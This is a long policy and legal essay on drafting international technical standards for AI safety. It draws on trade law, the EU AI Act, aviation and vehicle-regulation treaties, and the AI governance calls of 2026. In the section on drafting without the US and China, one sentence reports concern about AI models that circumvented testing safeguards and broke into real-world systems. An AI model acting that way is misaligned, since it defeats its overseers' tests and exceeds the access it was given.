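# Drafting Multilateral Technical Standards for AI Safety

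## What a multilateral technical standard is

A multilateral technical standard is a text that several states draft together to specify what a product must do, or how people must carry out an activity, in enough detail for an outsider to check. It may be binding or non-binding. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), a treaty under the International Maritime Organization, is a binding example that sets uniform standards for building, equipping and operating merchant ships. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists SOLAS among the precedents for AI but cautions that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions. As of late 2026, no group of states appears to have adopted a binding technical regulation for the most capable AI models.

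The usual argument for writing a multilateral standard is that it reduces divergence between countries. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for shared technical protocols for AI, argues that without common standards, the same system can count as low risk in one country and high risk in another, and its developer pays for the same assessment twice. The paper also acknowledges that standards can entrench large firms and shut out small ones, or firms from poorer countries, that lack the staff to deal with them.

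Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. That level changes as new models are released, so a legal text needs a more stable definition. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, uses a broader category, the general-purpose AI model. Its definition covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks (reprinted in an online edition under *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*).

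A developer safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The company writes the policy and can change it on its own. States may well borrow from such frameworks, but a framework by itself is neither a regulation nor a standard as trade lawyers use those terms.

### Regulation and standard

The working definitions come from Annex 1 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT Agreement), which aims to keep product rules from needlessly obstructing trade. A technical regulation is a document that "lays down product characteristics or their related processes and production methods", and compliance with it is mandatory. A standard is a document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use", and compliance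 with it is not mandatory. Either may cover only terminology, symbols or labels.

People often confuse standards with technical regulations, as *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2022), a handbook chapter from the American National Standards Institute, points out. Standards bodies add to the confusion because their own reference guide, ISO/IEC Guide 2, allows a standard to be mandatory or voluntary. The TBT Agreement deliberately departs from the guide by defining standards as voluntary and technical regulations as mandatory. "Multilateral technical standard" is used here in the guide's broader sense.

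Australia, defending its plain-packaging law for tobacco before a WTO panel, claimed that guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty were international standards. The panel disagreed, partly because the guidelines did not provide product requirements for common and repeated use, as the WTO's definition of a standard requires (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024, *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*). AI guidelines agreed at a summit could face the same objection, even if many governments support them.

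### One rule in three forms

As a principle, the rule "report serious incidents" is just that sentence, perhaps in a declaration. Any government can sign it, and nobody can say for certain who has broken it. Da Fonseca Azevedo criticizes international AI texts in general for this, arguing that their principles are abstract, hard to turn into obligations and hard to check. She allows them one use, since a government that has publicly committed to a value has to answer for it.

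Making the rule a law establishes who must act, which authority they answer to and by when. Suppose a statute requires developers to notify the national regulator within, say, fifteen days of learning of a serious incident. A developer who files on day sixteen has broken the law. But one company may comply with a two-line email and another with ninety pages of raw logs, and the regulator will struggle to tell whether both had the same failure.

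As a standard, the rule specifies the report's fields, their order, the severity scale and the date format. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how standards could require the logs behind such a report to record inputs and outputs, the model's identity and version, the data sources it drew on and any external actions it took through software tools, with synchronised clocks and some means of detecting tampering. It also calls for fixed fields and controlled vocabularies in public notices and other disclosures, so that readers can aggregate and compare them. In a standard, "The report shall state the model version" is a requirement, and replacing "shall" with "should" makes it a recommendation.

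Each form leaves out something that the next supplies. The AI Act already required providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents when the European Commission announced that it was preparing separate guidance on how to do so. Even a perfect reporting template doesn't oblige anyone to report incidents unless a law requires it.

### Performance, design and proof

Drafters can write the same demand in two ways. A design requirement prescribes the means, such as storing logs in a given file format, on two separate servers, for five years. A performance requirement states the result, for example that an outside investigator must be able to reconstruct from the logs what the model did in the hour before the incident. Article 2.8 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires states to prefer performance requirements "wherever appropriate". A performance requirement lets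 producers solve the problem in different ways, and it goes out of date more slowly than a list of file formats.

A performance requirement depends on someone measuring the result, and with AI this is harder than it sounds. Bisconti and Galisai note that the same model, with the same inputs and nominally the same settings, can give different outputs from one run to the next. They therefore propose to define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation, where older engineering practice might have expected identical outputs. Until two laboratories can repeat a measurement and agree, a performance requirement for a frontier model is not much easier to enforce than a principle. Design requirements are also better for some purposes, such as incident reporting, where regulators want every report to have the same fields and a developer's freedom to invent its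 own form has no obvious value.

Conformity assessment is the process of checking whether someone has met a requirement. The WTO definition covers sampling, testing, inspection, certification and the accreditation of those who carry them out. For the incident rule, an auditor might sample a developer's logs, look for incidents the developer never reported, and compare the reports it did file with the prescribed form. European product law provides for several procedures, from a provider's own internal control to full quality assurance involving a third party. States can therefore agree on a requirement and still disagree about who should check compliance.

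### Standards bodies and treaty bodies

A standards body is an organisation that writes voluntary standards through committees of experts, normally by consensus. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) expects such bodies to continue their work. In 2024, da Fonseca Azevedo counted 31 published SC 42 standards and 36 more in preparation, with 40 national standards bodies taking part and 25 observing.

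A treaty body is an organisation or committee, set up by states through a treaty, in which governments themselves adopt the text of a standard. The International Maritime Organization is the treaty body for SOLAS. The treaty determines what the body's decisions require of a state.

### How a voluntary standard acquires legal effect

A standards body has no power over anyone, so its text gains legal effect only when some other authority supplies it.

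The simplest way to make a standard binding is for a law to cite it and require compliance. If the incident statute adds that every report shall follow a named reporting standard, the fields on the standard's form become compulsory for every developer the statute covers, even though the text of the standard has not changed.

A softer approach leaves the standard voluntary and rewards its use. *Article 40* of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a high-risk AI system or general-purpose AI model meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to harmonised standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal. The presumption covers only the requirements that those standards address. The legal effect comes from the citation in the Journal, as Bisconti and Galisai stress, and it shifts the burden of proof. A developer that uses the cited reporting form does not have to defend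 its choice of each field, while one that uses its own form may comply just as well but has to show it.

Because the citation matters so much, the EU surrounds it with procedure:

- The Commission sends a request that names the legal provisions in need of support and sets target dates.
- A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drafts the text, with an annex that maps its requirements to specific provisions of the law.
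- Independent consultants, whom the Commission appoints, examine the map.
- National standards bodies comment and vote, and citation follows after adoption.

If the map is vague, Bisconti and Galisai warn, the presumption weakens and the risk of litigation grows.

Trade law is the remaining route, and it applies to governments, not companies. When a state needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, Article 2.4 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires the state to use that standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for the regulation. The state may refuse if the standard would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of reaching a legitimate objective, for instance because of fundamental climatic or geographical factors or fundamental technological problems. Article 2.4 does not require a state to regulate, so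 a country with no law on AI incidents could ignore an international standard for reporting them.

Article 2.5 gives states an incentive to follow international standards: if a regulation accords with them and pursues one of the agreement's listed objectives, such as safety or national security, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless someone proves otherwise. The tobacco panel read this narrowly. A regulation that borrows the relevant parts of a standard may satisfy Article 2.4, but it must accord with the standard to qualify for the presumption. For conformity assessment, Article 5.4 imposes a duty similar to Article 2.4's, with a longer list of exceptions that starts with national security. So a state might have to base its reporting form on an international one but still be able to keep its own method of auditing developers.

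It is doubtful how much of this applies to frontier models. The TBT Agreement excludes services, and the Brookings report *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* says this limits its relevance because many AI standards will apply to services. A model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service than a good. Still, governments have sometimes behaved as if the agreement applied. da Fonseca Azevedo describes how the EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO in 2021, including the parts on AI outside physical products, and how China then used the WTO's committee to object to the draft's definition of AI and its rules on access to source code. No tribunal has to follow that practice. She also found that WTO dispute settlement had yet to interpret the exception for technological problems, which is probably the one a reluctant state would invoke. The agreement also doesn't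 name the bodies whose standards count as international, though a WTO committee has tried to narrow that gap with six principles. For frontier models, trade law looks like the weakest of the three routes, since the other two, citation and presumption, need only a domestic legislature that wants them.

### Principles, mutual recognition and bans

Whether a text is legally binding does not determine how precise it is, so a binding text on AI need not be a technical standard. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is, in da Fonseca Azevedo's account, the first binding international commitment on the subject, but its duties are too general for an engineer to test a model against them. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, is not legally binding but is specific enough for third parties to certify companies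 against it.

Mutual recognition means that states accept each other's approvals. Article 6 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* encourages members to negotiate agreements to do this, provided each is satisfied with the competence of the other's assessors. For incident reporting, state A might accept an audit of a developer's reporting system by an auditor in state B. Neither state has to rewrite its rules, and they may share no common text beyond the agreement itself. Article 2.7 covers a related idea, equivalence, in which one state accepts another's differently worded regulation because it adequately serves the same objective. Both arrangements can work well between states whose rules are already close, but they are less useful where one state has no rule.

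A ban forbids an activity, whereas a technical standard usually specifies how to do it acceptably. The AI Act contains both, prohibiting some systems that manipulate human behaviour and setting technical requirements for other systems. The distinction is less clear in practice. For example, a treaty that barred the release of any model with an unresolved serious incident would still need a technical text to define "serious" and "unresolved".

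### The four drafting tasks

Suppose, then, that a group of states sits down to write a common rule on incident reports. The work divides into four tasks:

1. Reuse national rules. The drafters collect the reporting clauses that already exist, compare their triggers, deadlines and penalties, and decide what to carry over.
2. Review voluntary standards. If a standards body has published a reporting form, the drafters need to know whether two people who describe the same incident on it produce the same report, before any law depends on it.
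3. Find missing research. A severity scale for AI incidents presupposes some evidence about which failures lead to which harms. Where nobody has that evidence, somebody has to produce it, or the clause has to wait.
4. Settle disputes. Governments may disagree about whether a near miss counts as an incident, or about which foreign authorities may read the reports. The drafters have to find wording that both sides accept, or mark the disagreement in the text and carry on with the rest.

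## Who would draft, and with what legal force

The four drafting tasks require a group of states with the authority to carry them out and some agreement on what the finished text would oblige anyone to do. Neither exists yet for AI. Researchers proposed several arrangements in 2023 and 2024, and in the autumn of 2026 heads of government began publicly calling for something similar, but they have not assigned the work to anyone.

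### Certifying countries

One proposal would certify countries and leave companies to their own governments. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, describe an International AI Organization that would work roughly as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards for the oversight of civilian AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator supervises the companies on its territory.
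3. The organisation examines the state's oversight and certifies the state, or refuses to.
4. Participating states prohibit imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to those countries.

For the rule on incident reports, the organisation would check that a developer's home state has a law requiring the reports and a regulator that enforces it, but would not read the reports itself.

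Trager and colleagues contrast their scheme with a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked agency whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. The international organisation in their scheme would normally stay out of AI laboratories, so states with leading companies would have less reason to fear that inspections would leak technology. A national regulator can also respond to a violation more quickly. States that lack the staff to supervise developers could ask the organisation to do it for them.

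The scheme depends on the trade restrictions. International punishment often fails because each state would rather leave enforcement to the others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a state that kept buying from uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. States would then have to organise to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them. But the import ban is extremely broad. Once a country's firms use AI for design, accounting and logistics, almost anything it exports could count as embodying AI, and customs officers can't tell whether AI was used by inspecting goods such as car parts.

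The proposal also does not supply the minimum standards that states would have to agree on before its institutions began work. Trager and colleagues want governments to settle the structure within six months of a global summit and to develop the standards separately, so someone would still have to draft them.

### Setting standards and helping states apply them

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which Trager also co-wrote, puts less weight on sanctions. It proposes an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set international standards, help governments and developers apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance.

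Whether the organisation needs to do more than set standards depends on what states want from it. If they only want to harmonise their regulations, Ho and colleagues think that standards and practical help are enough. If states worry that a rival will neglect safety for geopolitical advantage, monitoring becomes necessary, and controls on inputs such as chips may be too. An incident-reporting form could therefore be useful with very little enforcement, but a limit on dangerous capabilities would probably need more. Ho and colleagues leave open how to persuade states to join, and they doubt that any such body could write standards as fast as the risks change.

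They also propose a separate commission to build scientific consensus on what advanced AI can do. The UN has since created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). A 2023 United Nations University paper argued that the UN should build norms rather than regulate technically. On that view, the UN could properly set up a scientific panel or issue a declaration of principles, but it should not write a test protocol for frontier models.

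### Choosing the governments

AI safety institutes are government bodies with technical staff who study and, in some countries, test advanced models. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argues that they could fill gaps in the ordinary standards process. The joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC waits for its members to propose work, moves slowly and typically revises a standard every five years. Most ISO and IEC standards are also behind a paywall, because royalties partly fund the two organisations.

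Fort compares three groupings through which the institutes could work. Governments could use all of them at once for different kinds of standard.

| Grouping | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (including the US, EU, UK and Japan, without China) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
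| The US and China, possibly with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| A global membership like that of the ISO/IEC subcommittee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting what happens inside a model |

The scores are Fort's judgements, not measurements, but the trade-off is plausible. A dozen like-minded governments can agree quickly on a threshold that the rest of the world has no particular reason to trust. The United States belongs to all three groupings but not to the coalitions that formed in the autumn of 2026, so those coalitions fit none of the three.

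### Comply or declare: the aviation model

Trager et al. and Ho et al. both cite the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a precedent. Its founding treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation, gives ICAO standards an unusual legal force. It lets a state depart from a standard it finds impracticable, but requires the state to notify ICAO of the differences.

Under Article 37, member states undertake to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO adopts standards and recommended practices to that end. Article 90 sets out the procedure. ICAO's Council, on which only some of the members sit, adopts a set of standards by a two-thirds vote and sends it to every member state. The standards take effect after three months, or a longer period if the Council chooses, unless a majority of members register their disapproval. No parliament has to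 ratify them. (Shipping treaties use a similar device for amendments.)

A state can still decline to follow a standard, but Article 38 requires it to notify ICAO of the difference immediately if it finds compliance impracticable or considers a different rule necessary. When the Council amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules to match has sixty days from the amendment's adoption to give notice. The Council must then tell all the other members of the difference.

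Suppose an AI body following this pattern adopted a standard requiring developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours on a fixed form. A state that accepts the form but wants to keep its fifteen-day deadline would file a difference on the deadline. It would remain in the system without breaking any rule, and other regulators would know that its reports might arrive late. A state that neither complied nor filed a difference would be in breach.

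States must comply with an ICAO standard or declare that they don't. An ICAO standard therefore falls between a mandatory rule and what the WTO calls a "standard", which is voluntary. A 1998 agreement on vehicle rules imposes a related duty to adopt a rule or explain why not.

The pressure to comply comes from Article 33 of the treaty, which requires states to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A state that falls below the minimum loses this right to recognition, and other states may turn its aircraft away, which matters a great deal to airlines because they need to land abroad. AI has no equivalent, because a model reaches foreign customers over the internet without needing a certificate. Filing a difference would therefore have no consequence for a state unless other states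 agreed on one, such as Trager's import ban. The filing procedure might still be worth copying, because it turns a general reluctance to sign into a public list of specific objections.

### Three appeals and no mandate

Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. Its signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

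Leaders from 20 states and the European Commission signed the call at the launch. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The call has little legal content. It creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. Trager and colleagues wanted to avoid that model.

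The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, comes closer to a drafting mandate. At the G7 summit in June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that several democracies would start building a platform for common AI standards within months, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*, and the call seems to result from that plan. Its signatories undertake to establish a shared framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, to uphold responsibility and accountability across the industry, and to develop information sharing and early warning. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that they also agreed to develop and adhere to common technical standards. One fairly concrete plan is for a public repository of non-sensitive risk assessments, in a standardised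 format that lets readers compare models, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

The first signatories were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with four civil society organisations and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. This list comes from the Canadian prime minister's office, as reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). Global News counts Japan among the initial endorsers, but Japan is not on the Canadian list. Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

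The Paris Call is not binding. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué gives no timetable for carrying it out and no sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow them up. This is a fair objection if the call is treated as a substitute for regulation. The call is also weak as a first step towards a common text, because it promises standards without setting a date or designating a drafting group, so signatories can delay indefinitely without breaking their promise.

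The UN and Barbados held the third event, the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, on 23 November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI risk management framework. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him as wanting them to develop it "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight. Gill had said beforehand that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety institutions, and would not be a treaty or a regulation. Many countries have little to build on. Gill cited figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries.

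Guterres asked for comparable assessments and common terminology rather than a single model for every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Assessments are comparable only if somebody specifies how to carry them out. A UN framework could thus create demand for technical standards while leaving other bodies to write them, which is close to the approach favored in the United Nations University paper.

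The organisers planned no negotiated outcome. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. The text is a political appeal by the hosts, and Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that it was still unclear which states would formally join. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will be responsible for meeting the one-year deadline.

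### Where the United States and China stand

The United States declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Olson, in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, considered the statement too vague to improve safety. Britain also declined, saying it lacked practical clarity on global governance. In February 2026 the US government rejected global governance of AI outright. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as reported by Karadeglija (2026) in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

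Washington's conduct has been less consistent than its speeches. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, according to SecurityWeek. Macron welcomed the admission that such models could be dangerous, but he called the response "strictly nationalist". The UN also expected a senior American diplomat in Bridgetown. Washington objects to an international body having a say over American companies, but it does not deny that frontier models pose risks, and it does not always stay away when others discuss them.

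China is friendlier to UN processes, at least formally. It was one of the 61 signatories of the 2025 Paris statement, according to TV3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*, and it has nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The UN also expected Chinese experts in Bridgetown. But China signed neither the Norwegian-Finnish call nor the Paris Call when they were launched, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of a commitment from Beijing or Washington after Bridgetown. A general statement about open and ethical AI commits a government to less than a promise of independent testing does, so China's signature in 2025 is weak evidence that it would accept a technical text.

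After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel is not a drafting committee, but it works well only if both governments have a similar idea of what an incident is. That fits Fort's view that a track with both countries suits process standards such as incident response plans. If the two governments agree on a working definition, other drafters would be unwise to write a different one.

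Both countries also belong to the G20. Britain holds its presidency in 2027, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI a main priority and to advance international standards, according to Libnanews. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so it is better suited to endorsing a text than to writing one.

### Drafting without them

Most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies. A text that neither government has joined may therefore look pointless.

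The main reason to draft it anyway is that a coalition can set terms for American companies without Washington's consent. A developer that wants customers in Germany or Spain has to follow European law, whatever its own government thinks of global governance. At Bridgetown, Macron argued in a video message that agreement to the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of market access. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants a more specific condition of purchase, the power to switch off the AI her government has bought. Barbados is too small a customer to insist on this alone. Thirty countries with the same clause in their procurement rules would be harder to ignore, but they need a common text to adopt.

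Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have already gone further than their government by signing the Paris Call, although Google and Meta were not among its first signatories. It would be awkward for the three signing companies to oppose standards they publicly agreed to help develop, but their signatures are non-binding and they can still lobby over the details.

The other argument is that absent states can join later. Trager and colleagues recommend that governments consider starting with a small group that they intend to expand, while they negotiate a wider agreement. The small group also serves as an outside option, since a state that expects the others to go ahead without it has more reason to negotiate. Aviation partly supports this argument. The Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago conference in 1944 and joined ICAO only in 1970, when the system was long established. But the United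 States, then the leading power in civil aviation, had convened the conference. The precedent shows that a technical regime can survive the absence of one great power, but surviving the absence of both would be much harder.

Market access, however, gives leverage to sellers as well as buyers. A coalition that excludes non-compliant models deprives its own firms and hospitals of some of the best systems available, and its domestic developers may have nothing as good to offer. The American directive of June also showed that a supplier's government is willing to cut off foreign users first, which weakens a coalition's threat to refuse the product.

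Conditions on market access also apply late in a model's life. The Norwegian-Finnish signatories were worried about AI models that had circumvented testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems, which can happen before a model has any customers. A coalition could make sales conditional on how a company behaves during development, for example by requiring it to report incidents from internal tests. But a Dutch regulator cannot easily find out what happened inside a laboratory in California. Certifying whole jurisdictions would address this if the United States submitted to certification, which it refuses to do.

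A text written without the two powers could also make them less likely to join. Either could decline to adopt rules it had no part in writing, or write its own and offer them to its trading partners. The drafters would then have produced one more divergent set of requirements. I worry less about the loss of technical expertise than I might have in 2024, because Britain and Japan have both offered their institutes' experience.

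On balance, the coalition has a good case for going ahead with duties that a company can meet on its own and a foreign regulator can check, such as filing incident reports in a common format. The case is poor for limits on training or capabilities, which the United States and China would each see as a concession to the other. A procedure for filing differences, as in aviation, would make it easier for either country to join later, because it could list the clauses it rejects without reopening the whole text. The coalition would have to set a limit in advance on how many differences a member may file, because membership would mean very little if a member could reject too many clauses.

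## How the 1998 vehicle agreement turns national rules into global ones

The coalitions of autumn 2026 have promised common AI standards but have not settled on a procedure for writing them. Vehicle regulators agreed on one in the *Agreement On Global Technical Regulations For Wheeled Vehicles, Equipment And Parts* (1998), a treaty under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) that countries from other regions can also join. The treaty sets out how governments collect their existing vehicle rules, compare them and turn them into a shared text called a global technical regulation.

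An Executive Committee of representatives from all the parties makes the decisions, and working parties of experts draft the regulations. Both meet within the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where carmakers and other organisations can speak but only governments vote.

### Which rules qualify

Article 4 sets conditions for both the national rules that governments put forward as a basis for global regulations and the finished global regulations themselves. Each rule must clearly describe the vehicles or parts it covers, provide for a high level of protection, and include the test method manufacturers use to demonstrate compliance. Wherever appropriate, it must state performance requirements instead of design requirements.

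The condition about test methods would probably exclude much AI law. A statute that required developers to manage catastrophic risks but included no way to measure whether they had would not qualify. A duty to report incidents within fifteen days would be more likely to qualify, because an auditor can check dates and forms.

Article 4 also lets a global regulation set more than one level of stringency, mainly so that developing countries can use it without meeting the strictest level.

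### The Compendium of Candidates

Under Article 5, any party can nominate a rule that it has applied, applies now or has adopted for future use. The party submits the text, any available evidence on technology, benefits and costs, and a list of the voluntary standards it knows of on the same subject. The Executive Committee then votes on whether to enter the rule in the Compendium of Candidates, a public list of rules that may later serve as a basis for global ones.

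One third of the votes is enough to list a rule, provided that the third includes the European Union (the "European Community" in the treaty), Japan or the United States. The committee counts the third both by parties and by votes cast, and uses whichever count favours listing. The low threshold makes sense because listing only requires drafters to look at the rule if they take up its subject.

The condition about the three large markets applies only if at least one of them has joined the treaty. An AI agreement could copy this condition and name the EU, the United States and China. If only the EU joined, no rule could enter the list without its vote, but the absence of the other two would not block any rule.

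A listed rule drops off the list after five years unless the committee votes to keep it. It also drops off when a global regulation covers the same subject, or when the government that nominated it asks for its removal. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks the forum's documents, lists requests for renewal. In 2025 the United States asked to renew the listings of its standards for lamps, passenger-car brakes and tyres, as it had in 2020. Japan asked in 2023 to keep its method for measuring exhaust emissions on the road. Nearly all the other requests since 2020 came from the United States. European governments probably need the list less, because drafters must review regulations made under the older 1958 agreement whether or not anyone nominates them.

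### Merging old rules and writing new ones

When listed rules or 1958 regulations already cover a subject, a party can propose to harmonise them under Article 6.2. If the Executive Committee refers the proposal to a working party, the experts have to do the following:

1. Review every listed rule and every 1958 regulation that addresses the same elements of performance, along with the documents attached to them.
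2. Review any available assessments of functional equivalence, meaning findings that two differently worded rules secure the same safety result. This includes assessments of related standards.
3. Check the draft against its stated objective and the conditions of Article 4.
4. Send the committee the recommended text and a report with all the data they considered, their reasons, and an explanation for rejecting any alternative.

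The committee can send the work back if it finds the review inadequate. The written explanation lets a government whose rule was not chosen see whether the experts had evidence against the rule or just preferred another. It also helps whoever has to amend the regulation ten years later.

Article 6.3 sets out a separate procedure for subjects that no listed rule or 1958 regulation addresses. Because there are no existing rules to merge, the experts examine whether the proposed rule is technically and economically feasible, what its benefits are, and how its cost-effectiveness compares with that of the alternatives. Amendments to an existing global regulation follow the same procedure, so even a small change needs the same kind of report as a new rule.

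Both paths rely on evidence that already exists. The UNECE agreement refers to "available" documentation and to objective data "to the extent possible". It requires experts to consider feasibility but has no step for commissioning a study, and no budget for one. The committee can ask for more work, but somebody else has to pay for it. (The forum has sometimes regulated in phases instead, as it did with hydrogen vehicles.)

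In practice, governments look for evidence in their own countries. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) in January to collect comments on a draft regulation for automated driving. It asked for technical, scientific or economic data supporting or challenging any of the requirements. It allowed thirty days for responses, so respondents would have to rely on studies they had already finished.

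### Consensus, and what a vote commits a state to

A global regulation needs a consensus vote, which means that no party present and voting objects. Under Annex B of the UNECE agreement, abstentions do not prevent consensus, so a government that is merely unenthusiastic can abstain. Objecting is slightly harder. The objector must send the UN secretary-general a written explanation within sixty days, although the agreement sets no standard for the explanation. If the objector misses the deadline, it is counted as having voted in favour.

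A vote in favour does not oblige a state to adopt the regulation. Under Article 7, the state must put it through its own rule-making procedure and try to reach a decision quickly. It then has sixty days to notify the secretary-general of its decision, with reasons if it decides against adoption. If it has not decided after a year, it must report on its progress then and each year after that until it decides. It may also, without changing its own law, admit products that comply with the regulation.

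The vehicle agreement imposes a weaker duty than aviation's rule that states must comply or declare a difference. A state can remain undecided indefinitely as long as it keeps filing reports, and a state that abstained need not file them. This probably helps explain why the United States takes part. Its agencies keep the final decision, and the preamble recognises every party's right to maintain stricter rules.

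### Two agreements, one text

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted rules for automated driving systems, which perform the entire driving task while active. These rules are the closest existing precedent for a technical regulation on frontier AI. Manufacturers already use AI for safety-critical functions in vehicles, and regulators had no simple test to show that a driverless car is safe.

The forum adopted the same technical requirements under both of its agreements. The 1958 agreement uses type approval, which means a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. According to AFP's report on CTV News, a manufacturer with approval in one member country can sell in the others without further controls. Of the two agreements, the United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 one, which provides no mutual recognition.

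The voting rules also differ. The Council of the EU says a qualified majority is enough under the 1958 agreement, whereas the 1998 agreement requires consensus. Under the 1958 agreement, the regulation then takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, and individual states can still opt out, according to a United Nations depositary notice (2026).

| | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
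|---|---|---|
| Name of the text | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
| Vote needed | Qualified majority | Consensus |
| Effect on manufacturers | Applies in every member state that has not opted out, once the objection period ends | None until a member state adopts it or accepts products under it |
| Approvals from abroad | Members recognise them | No mutual recognition |

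The text had to suit countries that check compliance in very different ways. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Australia belongs to the 1958 agreement but does not issue type approvals, so the drafters tried to keep the substance separate from the method of approval. One late amendment to the global regulation, UNECE's *ADS*, replaced "approval authority" with "assessment". Drafters of AI rules could do the same, since some governments will want a public body to approve models and others will prefer to let developers certify their own.

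### Where the text came from

Estimates of how long the work took depend on the starting point. The law firm Sidley puts it at roughly ten years in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Canada's delegate also went back a decade, to early groups on automated driving and automatic steering. NHTSA counts five years of work on draft regulations. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) separates a decade of groundwork from two years of intensive drafting.

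Japan's delegate told the forum in June 2026 that the group responsible had held eleven hybrid and twenty-four online meetings during those two years. The session record appears with the project's final report, UNECE's *ADS* (2026). The official draft, UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2025), dates from 10 November 2025, about seven months before the vote. The two-year figure may be a poor guide to how long an AI text would take, because earlier groups had already worked on functional requirements and validation methods.

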